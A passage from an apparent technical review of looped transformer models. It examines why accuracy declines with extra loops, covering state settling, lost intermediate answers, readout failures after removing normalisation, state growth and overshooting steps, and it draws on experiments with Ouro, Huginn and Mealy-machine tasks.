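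The condition is hard to apply to a real model. The margin is difficult to compute when the state has thousands of dimensions. Rₜ includes loops that nobody has run, so experimenters have to assume that the observed shrinking will continue. That assumption would be wrong in the connectivity example, where the weight on the graph falls by about one percentage point between loops 6 and 7 but by almost 40 between loops 10 and 11.

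### Does the state have to settle?

The Lyapunov exponent determines whether a run is classified as settling, marginal or drifting. It measures how quickly a tiny difference between two states grows or shrinks. At −0.05, the cut-off for settling, the difference shrinks by about 5% per loop. On Sudoku, removing the settling term from CoRE raised the exponent from −0.06 to +0.10, and the model lost most of its accuracy on harder boards.

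The reverse experiment also worked in one case. Viakhirev and colleagues added the term to a plain loop that had scored 0.12 on the first unseen addition rung and had lost up to 0.91 in accuracy with extra loops. Its score rose to 0.88, and extra loops no longer reduced accuracy. Penalising changes in the answer instead, while leaving the state free, produced neither improvement. On reachability, a model trained this way reached over 0.9 accuracy, then lost almost all of its accuracy on the worst rung.

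These interventions are good evidence that the training term affects long runs. They don't prove that settling is the only reason, since the term could change other things too. More settling also isn't always better. With a much heavier penalty, CoRE had perfect training accuracy on Sudoku but solved none of the harder boards. When the Universal Transformer variant was trained on addition with the term, its score fell by 0.17 instead of 0.59, but its best score was also lower, at 0.54 instead of 0.72.

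On some tasks, a model fails if its state settles. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) trained looped transformers on Rule 30, a fixed rule that changes a row of cells chaotically. Each loop has to produce the next row, so the correct answer keeps changing. The models were trained with 1 to 12 loops. Across five runs of the plain design, the highest loop count at which at least 95% of rows were still fully correct ranged from 18 to 31. Multiplying the old state by 0.9 before adding each update kept more than 99% of rows correct, on average, at 60 loops.

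In these modified models, the exponent was about −0.1. Small errors faded while the rows went on changing, so a negative exponent doesn't prove that a state has stopped moving. To show that, experimenters need to measure the movement itself. On a task like Rule 30, they also need to score each loop against the correct row for that loop, because scoring every loop against one fixed row would make a perfect model's accuracy appear to collapse.

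### Huginn's collapse on short questions

Viakhirev and colleagues also gave Huginn short questions with single-token answers. On the digit-carry test, accuracy was 0.31 at four loops, 0.69 at eight and 0.00 from 32 onwards, by which point Huginn answered every question with the same wrong token. On a digit-copying test, accuracy peaked at two loops and was already zero at four.

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with loop counts averaging about 32, so this collapse happens within its trained range. The collapse also depends on the questions, since Huginn's accuracy on ARC-Easy peaked at 32 loops. The prompts contained no worked examples, so if the shared wrong token isn't a digit, part of the collapse could be a failure to answer in the expected form. A report on such a test should therefore name the token.

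The carry test shows that a stable answer is a poor signal to stop. Stopping when the answer no longer changed gave an accuracy of 0.56, compared with 0.74 for the best fixed loop count. The number of loops before answers stopped changing also varied little with difficulty. For sums with one-, two-, three- and four-digit numbers, the medians were 12, 12, 10 and 12 loops.

Viakhirev and colleagues tracked Huginn's state for each of 2,585 tokens and found none for which it settled, even where the answer had stopped changing. They take this as an example of how a constant answer does not guarantee a settled state. Geiping and colleagues had reported that the state does settle for many tokens, so the result may depend on the prompts or on how strictly one defines settling.

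Viakhirev and colleagues then tried to repair the model by training a small set of added weights to pull its state after 16 to 128 loops towards the original model's state after eight. The training used no correct answers. At 128 loops, digit copying rose from zero to 100% in all ten training runs. On the carry test, accuracy levelled off at about 0.60, but the answers hardly depended on the question, so they don't count this as restored computation even though it matches most of the original peak. No repaired model beat the original's best result at any loop count.

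## Finding out why accuracy falls after too many loops

A falling accuracy curve shows that extra loops do harm but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the model finds an answer and then loses it, stopping earlier or changing the training can help. If the readout can no longer decode the state, a new readout may help. None of these changes will help much with questions the model never solved.

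### Four causes of one falling curve

Suppose a model gets 64% of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right after four loops and 55% after 16. A wrong answer at loop 16 has at least four possible explanations:

- The model never computed the answer, and if it was right at loop 4, it was lucky.
- The model computed the answer, but later loops overwrote it.
- The state still contains the answer, but in a form that the readout can't use.
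- A loop changed the state in a helpful direction but moved it too far.

These explanations can overlap, since a step that goes too far may overwrite the answer. The outputs saved from a loop sweep can make some explanations more likely, but telling them apart usually requires an intervention.

| Cause | Typical pattern in the saved outputs | Test that goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Never computed | The question is rarely right for several loops in a row | Try easier questions of the same kind |
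| Computed and lost | Right for several loops, then a different allowed answer | Swap or reset states during the run |
| Readout doesn't fit | Answers outside the allowed set, or one answer to everything | Train a new readout on the same states |
| Step too long | The correct answer loses support in a single loop | Apply only part of the step |

### What the saved outputs can show

A good first step is to measure accuracy on the questions the model solved at an earlier loop. When Gan and colleagues ran SanSi for 16 loops, twice as many as in training, 5.1% of all answers went from right to wrong between loops 8 and 16, and 3.3% went from wrong to right. About 72% of answers were right at loop 8, so roughly 7% of those correct answers were wrong by loop 16.

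Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Counting a question as solved only if the answer is right at four consecutive loops reduces this problem, because a model that guessed yes or no at random at each loop would pass on only one question in 16.

Late changes aren't always harmful. *LoopCD* (2026) examined words where another candidate had ranked above the final choice at some point in the second half of a 32-loop run. These made up only 2–3% of the generated text. Replacing the final choice with its most frequent rival sometimes fixed an error but more often made a correct answer wrong.

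The share of answers outside the allowed set helps detect a readout problem. To measure it, the experimenter takes the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary. A scorer that compares only "yes" and "no" hides this failure, so it's useful to score the same run both ways. If accuracy stays at 64% when only the two allowed answers count but drops to zero over the whole vocabulary, the model still ranks the right answer above the wrong one and has only stopped answering in the expected form.

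If one answer dominates, the output has largely stopped depending on the question. This happened when Huginn collapsed on the digit-carry test. Entropy, measured over the whole vocabulary, then shows whether the model is spreading its probability over many words or is confident in the wrong one. Entropy can fall because the model has become more confident in a useless answer, so a fall doesn't mean the model has recovered.

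The choice of measure can matter as much as the loop count. Olszowiec and colleagues ran the Ouro models for six loops and tested how well each loop predicted the next word of the prompt. The base models did best at loop 3 or 4. The smaller base model's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0% with the extra loops, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from a low of 0.057 to 0.087. The Thinking models predicted most prompts best after one or two loops. Yet the larger Thinking model solves many more problems with three loops than with two, so getting worse at predicting the prompt doesn't imply getting worse at solving the problem.

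### A machine with a known answer at every step

An experimenter needs to know what a correct computation would produce at every stage to tell answers the model lost from answers it never reached. Zhou and colleagues used a task that makes this possible. Its Mealy machines move between states and produce an output at each move. In the small example below, each entry gives the next state and the output.

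| Current state | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, output 1 | A, output 0 |
| B | A, output 0 | C, output 1 |
| C | C, output 0 | B, output 1 |

Starting from A, the actions 0, 1, 1 move the machine to B, then C, then back to B, with outputs 1, 1, 1. The actions 0, 0, 1 move it to B, then back to A, and then leave it at A, with outputs 1, 0, 0. Both sequences end with action 1, but its effect depends on the state the earlier actions produced.

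The real machines had four, six or eight states. The looped model had a two-layer block and ran one loop per action in training. An answer counted as right only if both the state and the output were right, so guessing would succeed about 6% to 13% of the time.

When training scored only the answer after the last action, three models got 100% of 32-action questions right at loop 32. Their average accuracy fell to 60.8% one loop later and was 22.3% at loop 64. The models had already solved these same questions, so the fall can't be due to the questions being too hard. The speed of the decline varied a lot between training runs. Among six models tested on other questions, accuracy at loop 33 ranged from 51.6% to 94.1%.

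### Training affects whether answers last

Zhou and colleagues then changed what training required. The table shows average accuracy on the last answer, with three models per row.

| What training scored | Loop 32 | Loop 64 | Loop 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last answer | 100% | 22.3% | 22.1% |
| Every answer | 100% | 94.3% | 82.2% |
| One answer at a random position | 100% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| The last answer, with random loop counts | 100% | 97.9% | 86.3% |
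| The same, with shortened gradients | 69.3% | 58.5% | 38.1% |

In the third row, as in the first, only one answer per question was scored, but it could be at any position. The model might have to report its eighth answer at loop 32, long after computing it at loop 8, so training rewarded keeping early answers readable. Training never tested the 32nd answer after loop 32, so the ability to keep that answer readable in later loops must have carried over from earlier positions.

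The last two rows test progressive training, Bansal and colleagues' method for preventing overthinking. Both conditions used the same questions and loop counts, but in the last row, training didn't adjust the early loops of the restarted runs. Two of the three models in that row never got above 60% at any loop count, so their low accuracy at loop 64 is mostly a failure to learn the task. Only the third learned the task fully and then lost accuracy with more loops, falling from 100% at loop 40 to 26.6% at loop 96. These tests adapted the method to a different kind of network, so they don't show that progressive training fails on the mazes and strings it was designed for.

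### Swapping states to check the computation

In the models trained only on the last answer, the answers to early actions had mostly faded by loop 32. No test question had all 32 answers right at that loop, even though the last answer was always right. Someone who looked only at loop 32 might conclude that these models skip the intermediate steps.

The state swap described earlier rules this out. In the small example, the first run is in state C after its second action, and the second run is in state A. If the model's vector at that position carries the machine's state, copying it from the second run into the first should change the next answer from "B, output 1" to "A, output 0". A simulator gives the correct continuation for every such swap.

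All 237 usable pairs passed this test in each of the ten models. Zhou and colleagues excluded another 19 pairs in which both runs had the same correct continuation, because a model that ignored the swap would have passed on them. By loop 32, almost none of the 237 continuations was still fully readable.

The models therefore computed and used the intermediate answers before losing them, in the sense that the model's own readout no longer gives those answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the information has disappeared from the state or is still there in another form.

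Zhou and colleagues also located the first failures, using 771 cases in six models where the answer was right at loop 32 and wrong at loop 33. Just before loop 33, they reset the vectors at the last two positions to their values from loop 31, and all 771 answers were right again. Resetting only the second-to-last position repaired 585 answers, and resetting only the last repaired 143. This places the failure in the last two positions but doesn't explain it, because resetting both largely repeats loop 32, which had given the right answer. The repair also didn't last, as accuracy over all questions at loop 34 was 63.7% with the reset and 65.5% without it.

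### A readable answer in an unusable state

A model whose answers stay readable can also fail if something stops its states from changing. Zhou and colleagues used a method they call freezing, which saves each action's vector at the loop where the action's answer first appears and restores it after every later loop. As a control, they saved only the answers and let the states keep changing.

Almost all the saved answers were correct. But freezing the states reduced accuracy on the last answer from 100% to 4.1% in the models trained on random positions, and to 6.3% in those trained with random loop counts. These two groups had kept their answers best.

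The errors start at the third action. To compute the answer there, the model uses the vectors for the first two actions. Freezing the first vector after loop 1 makes it miss one update, which cut accuracy at the third action to 68% in the models trained only on the last answer. Later errors built on earlier ones. Freezing each vector two loops later restored 99.8% accuracy in the random-position models, and the random-loop-count models needed a delay of four loops.

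The maze network that Bansal and colleagues released behaves similarly. It solved all 32 test mazes at every loop count from 25 to 120. When Zhou and colleagues froze each pixel as soon as its answer stopped changing, the network solved none. It solved 28 when they delayed the freeze by two loops, and all 32 when they delayed it by four.

If accuracy falls under an exit rule that stops some words before others, the cause may be that later words received unfinished states, even if every early answer was right when the rule stopped it. An ordinary loop sweep doesn't have this problem because it gives every word the same number of loops.

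The evidence on lost answers comes mainly from one artificial task and one small architecture, with three to ten training runs per comparison. The maze check used a single network. The task also makes the results unusually easy to interpret, because each answer appears at a predictable loop and a simulator supplies the correct result of every swap. Neither is true of language models. Replacing a whole vector can also change more than the machine's state. For example, the changing vectors might carry information to later positions about how far the run has progressed, and freezing them would stop that signal too.

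### Removing normalisation from Ouro

Ouro provides an example of a readout failure. The model rescales each word's vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation, both between loops and before the readout. In the same experiment as their identity check, Viakhirev and colleagues removed the normalisation between loops but kept it before the readout. The table compares the original and altered models on the circuit questions, with four worked examples in each prompt.

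| Loops | Ouro-2.6B | Ouro-2.6B, altered | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-1.4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 53.0% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 50.0% | 59.1% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 62.7% | 5.8% | 60.0% | 0% |
| 4 (trained) | 64.2% | 0% | 61.9% | 0% |
| 8 | 59.8% | 0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| 16 | 59.0% | 0% | 53.0% | 0% |
| 32 | 58.3% | 0% | 52.4% | 0% |

The unaltered 2.6-billion-parameter model loses about six points between loops 4 and 32, most of them by loop 8. The smaller model ends only 2.4 points above the 50% floor, so by then there is little evidence that it solves any of the circuits.

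The most plausible explanation for the altered models' zeros, as for Huginn's near-zero scores on this task, is that the top choice is not an allowed answer. The other measurements support this. An ordinary loss of ability can't explain the zeros, since guessing or repeating one allowed answer would still score about 50%. A model could also score zero by reversing every correct answer, but it would have to compute the correct answers first.

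At four loops, the altered Ouro-2.6B had an entropy of 12.1 bits, compared with 0.95 for the original. An even split between two answers would give 1 bit, and an even spread over the whole vocabulary about 15, so the altered model was spreading its probability over thousands of words. By loop 32, its entropy had fallen to 5.7 bits and it gave the same answer 83% of the time, but its accuracy was still zero. That answer must have been outside the allowed set, because an allowed answer given that often would have been right on many questions.

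### Testing the state and the readout separately

If removing the normalisation had damaged only the readout, a new classifier should still be able to find the answers in the state. Viakhirev and colleagues trained a linear probe on the altered Ouro-2.6B's states after loop 4. It got 55.6% right, compared with 51.9% for a probe trained on shuffled answers. On the original model, a probe got 67.4% right, slightly above the model's own 64.2%. Removing the normalisation had therefore damaged the state as well as the output. However, Shalev Merin's work on hidden digits showed that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is gone.

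Viakhirev and colleagues tested this more directly in small models. They trained the models with normalisation and then removed it, which reduced median accuracy at four loops from 99.8% to 63.9%. Retraining only the readout raised accuracy to 75.6%, and ten times as much readout training added almost nothing. When they also retrained the last layer of the shared block, accuracy returned to 99.6%.

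They conclude that the damage lies in the last layer and the readout together. The new readout recovered no more than a third of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that the readout wasn't the only problem. The full recovery from retraining the last layer is harder to interpret. That layer runs in every loop, so retraining it changes the computation itself, and the model may have partly relearned the task. Even the smaller gain is partly due to extra training, since the new readout also raised accuracy at one loop, where removing the normalisation has no effect.

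In models trained from scratch, normalisation made extra loops less usable. The comparison uses accuracy on circuit questions, averaged over 16 training runs per design, and all models were trained with four loops.

| Loops | Trained with normalisation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 77.2% | 99.7% |
| 16 | 61.8% | 98.1% |
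| 32 | 58.4% | 93.2% |

Viakhirev and colleagues argue that extra loops stay usable only if the loop works the same way as it did in training. That explains why removing normalisation from a trained model breaks it. It doesn't explain the results in the table, where both designs run as trained but only one loses accuracy sharply. The collapse of the altered Ouro is also weak evidence about the original's slow decline, because it results from a change that the released model doesn't have.

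### Growth that the training loss can't detect

A common suspicion is that the state simply grows until the model breaks. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, explain how such growth can escape the training loss. Write the state as su, where s is its size and u its direction. A readout that begins with normalisation sees only u, so changing s doesn't change the prediction or its loss. But without normalisation between loops, the next loop still receives the full state:

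su → su + b(u)

The block normalises its input, so its contribution b(u) depends only on the state's direction u. If b(u) keeps pointing partly along u, the state grows with every loop, and the loss for the current loop does not limit this growth.

Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 million and 129 million parameters, using four loops and computing a loss after each one. With a normalised readout, the average size of the final state reached about 39,000 in the smaller model and 56,000 in the larger. With a readout sensitive to size, it was 44 and 77. With the normalised readout and a penalty on size, it was 17 and 22.

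The large states made the extra loops almost useless, because a contribution of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one. A sideways push of 10 turns a vector of length 100 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 10,000 by only 0.06 degrees. The models with large states could stop after one loop with less than a 1% increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, while the others kept improving up to loop 4. The large states didn't make accuracy collapse, and growth of this kind should produce a flat curve.

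Before each loop after the first, Sharma and Vu also reset every state to the size it had after loop 1. This changed the prediction loss by at most 0.006, so the later growth contributes little to the predictions. The test doesn't show how the models would behave with small states, because the reset states were still 40% to 55% as large as before.

In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) found that the state of a 30-million-parameter model trained on chains of artificial facts kept growing without a decline in accuracy. The direction of the normalised state turned by a median of 53 degrees at the loop where the correct answer appeared, but by only about one degree per loop eight loops later. The continued growth had almost no effect on the output, and at most 7% of the answers at any chain length changed within the loops checked. These results come from a single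 training recipe and random seed, but they are a counterexample to the idea that growth must ruin an answer.

### Steps that go too far

Guo and colleagues propose that some harmful loops point in a useful direction but overshoot. They take the state before a loop, H, and the state after it, H⁺, and measure the model's support for the correct answer at points along the line between them. On mathematics problems, support means the average log-probability of the correct solution's tokens. If α is the fraction of the step taken, the change in support is approximately

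φ(α) = Aα + Qα²,

where A is the initial slope and Q describes how the slope changes. With A = 0.4 and Q = −0.6, the full step lowers support by 0.2, but a quarter of the step raises it by 0.06. Guo and colleagues call this a finite-step failure, meaning that the direction helps at first and the full step does harm.

They measured this at the step from loop 4 to loop 5 in Ouro, the first step beyond its trained loop count, and at the step from loop 19 to loop 20 in Huginn, well within its trained range. The table gives the share of harmful steps that were finite-step failures.

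| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 49.2% | 40.2% | 4.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 1.9% |
| Huginn | 22.2% | 14.5% | 1.4% |

In every case, most of the harmful steps had no helpful direction to begin with, and this was true of nearly all of them on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. Overshooting can therefore explain a substantial part of the harm on mathematics problems but very little on HellaSwag.

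Among the finite-step failures, taking only a quarter of the step raised support for the correct solution above its starting level in 72% to 83% of cases across four sets of questions. This shows that the step's direction was useful, but it doesn't amount to a repair. Guo and colleagues fed the model the correct solution and measured support for it immediately after the shortened step, without letting the model continue looping or write its own answer. Choosing the best fraction for each question also requires the correct answer. Choosing the better of the old and new states, as a perfect exit rule would, would give most of the total gain.

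We should also expect some finite-step failures because of how support is measured. In Ouro, moving in a straight line through the state before the readout's last linear layer changes each word's score at a constant rate. The log-probability of the correct word then always curves downwards, so a full step gains less than its initial slope suggests. Even a random step may raise the log-probability slightly at first but lower it by the end. Repeating the test with random steps of the same length would show how many failures to expect if the loop did no useful computation.

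### Where the explanations conflict

Viakhirev and colleagues present their results as evidence against Sharma and Vu's account. In the altered Ouro models, the state never exceeded about twice its size at loop 1, so growth didn't cause the collapse. In the small models trained from scratch without normalisation, the state grew almost fivefold over the loops, yet accuracy held. With normalisation, the state grew by less than half and accuracy fell. This is strong evidence against the general claim that growth causes failure.

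But Sharma and Vu say that growth makes extra loops ineffective, not that it always ruins answers, and this fits the small models well. If the state grows while the block's contribution stays about the same size, each loop changes the state's direction less, so a finished answer is more likely to last. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, although they didn't measure the size of the steps. The same effect is a drawback when the model hasn't finished its computation.

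The unlimited growth that Sharma and Vu describe is unlikely in Ouro or Huginn, because Ouro normalises its state between loops and Huginn does so inside its block. Zhou and colleagues' explanation doesn't transfer directly to Ouro. Their worst models were not rewarded for keeping an answer after the loop where training scored it, whereas Ouro's training loss covers all four loops for every word. The explanation could still apply after loop 4, because Ouro's training doesn't reward keeping an answer beyond that point.

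Overshooting and normalisation may be parts of the same explanation for Ouro's slow decline. Normalising between loops keeps the state from growing, so later steps don't automatically become smaller relative to it. The block can then keep moving the state too far after the useful computation is done. No experiment has yet tested this combined explanation.

An experimenter could run two tests on circuit questions that Ouro gets right at loops 3 and 4 but wrong at loop 8. The first would train a new readout on loop-8 states from other questions and apply it to these. The second would rerun the model with shorter steps after loop 4. If the new readout recovered the answers, the loop-8 state would still contain them. If only the shorter steps recovered them, overshooting would be the better explanation. Both tests should also include questions that Ouro got wrong at loop 4, because extra training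 or a different path can produce correct answers that the model didn't have before.
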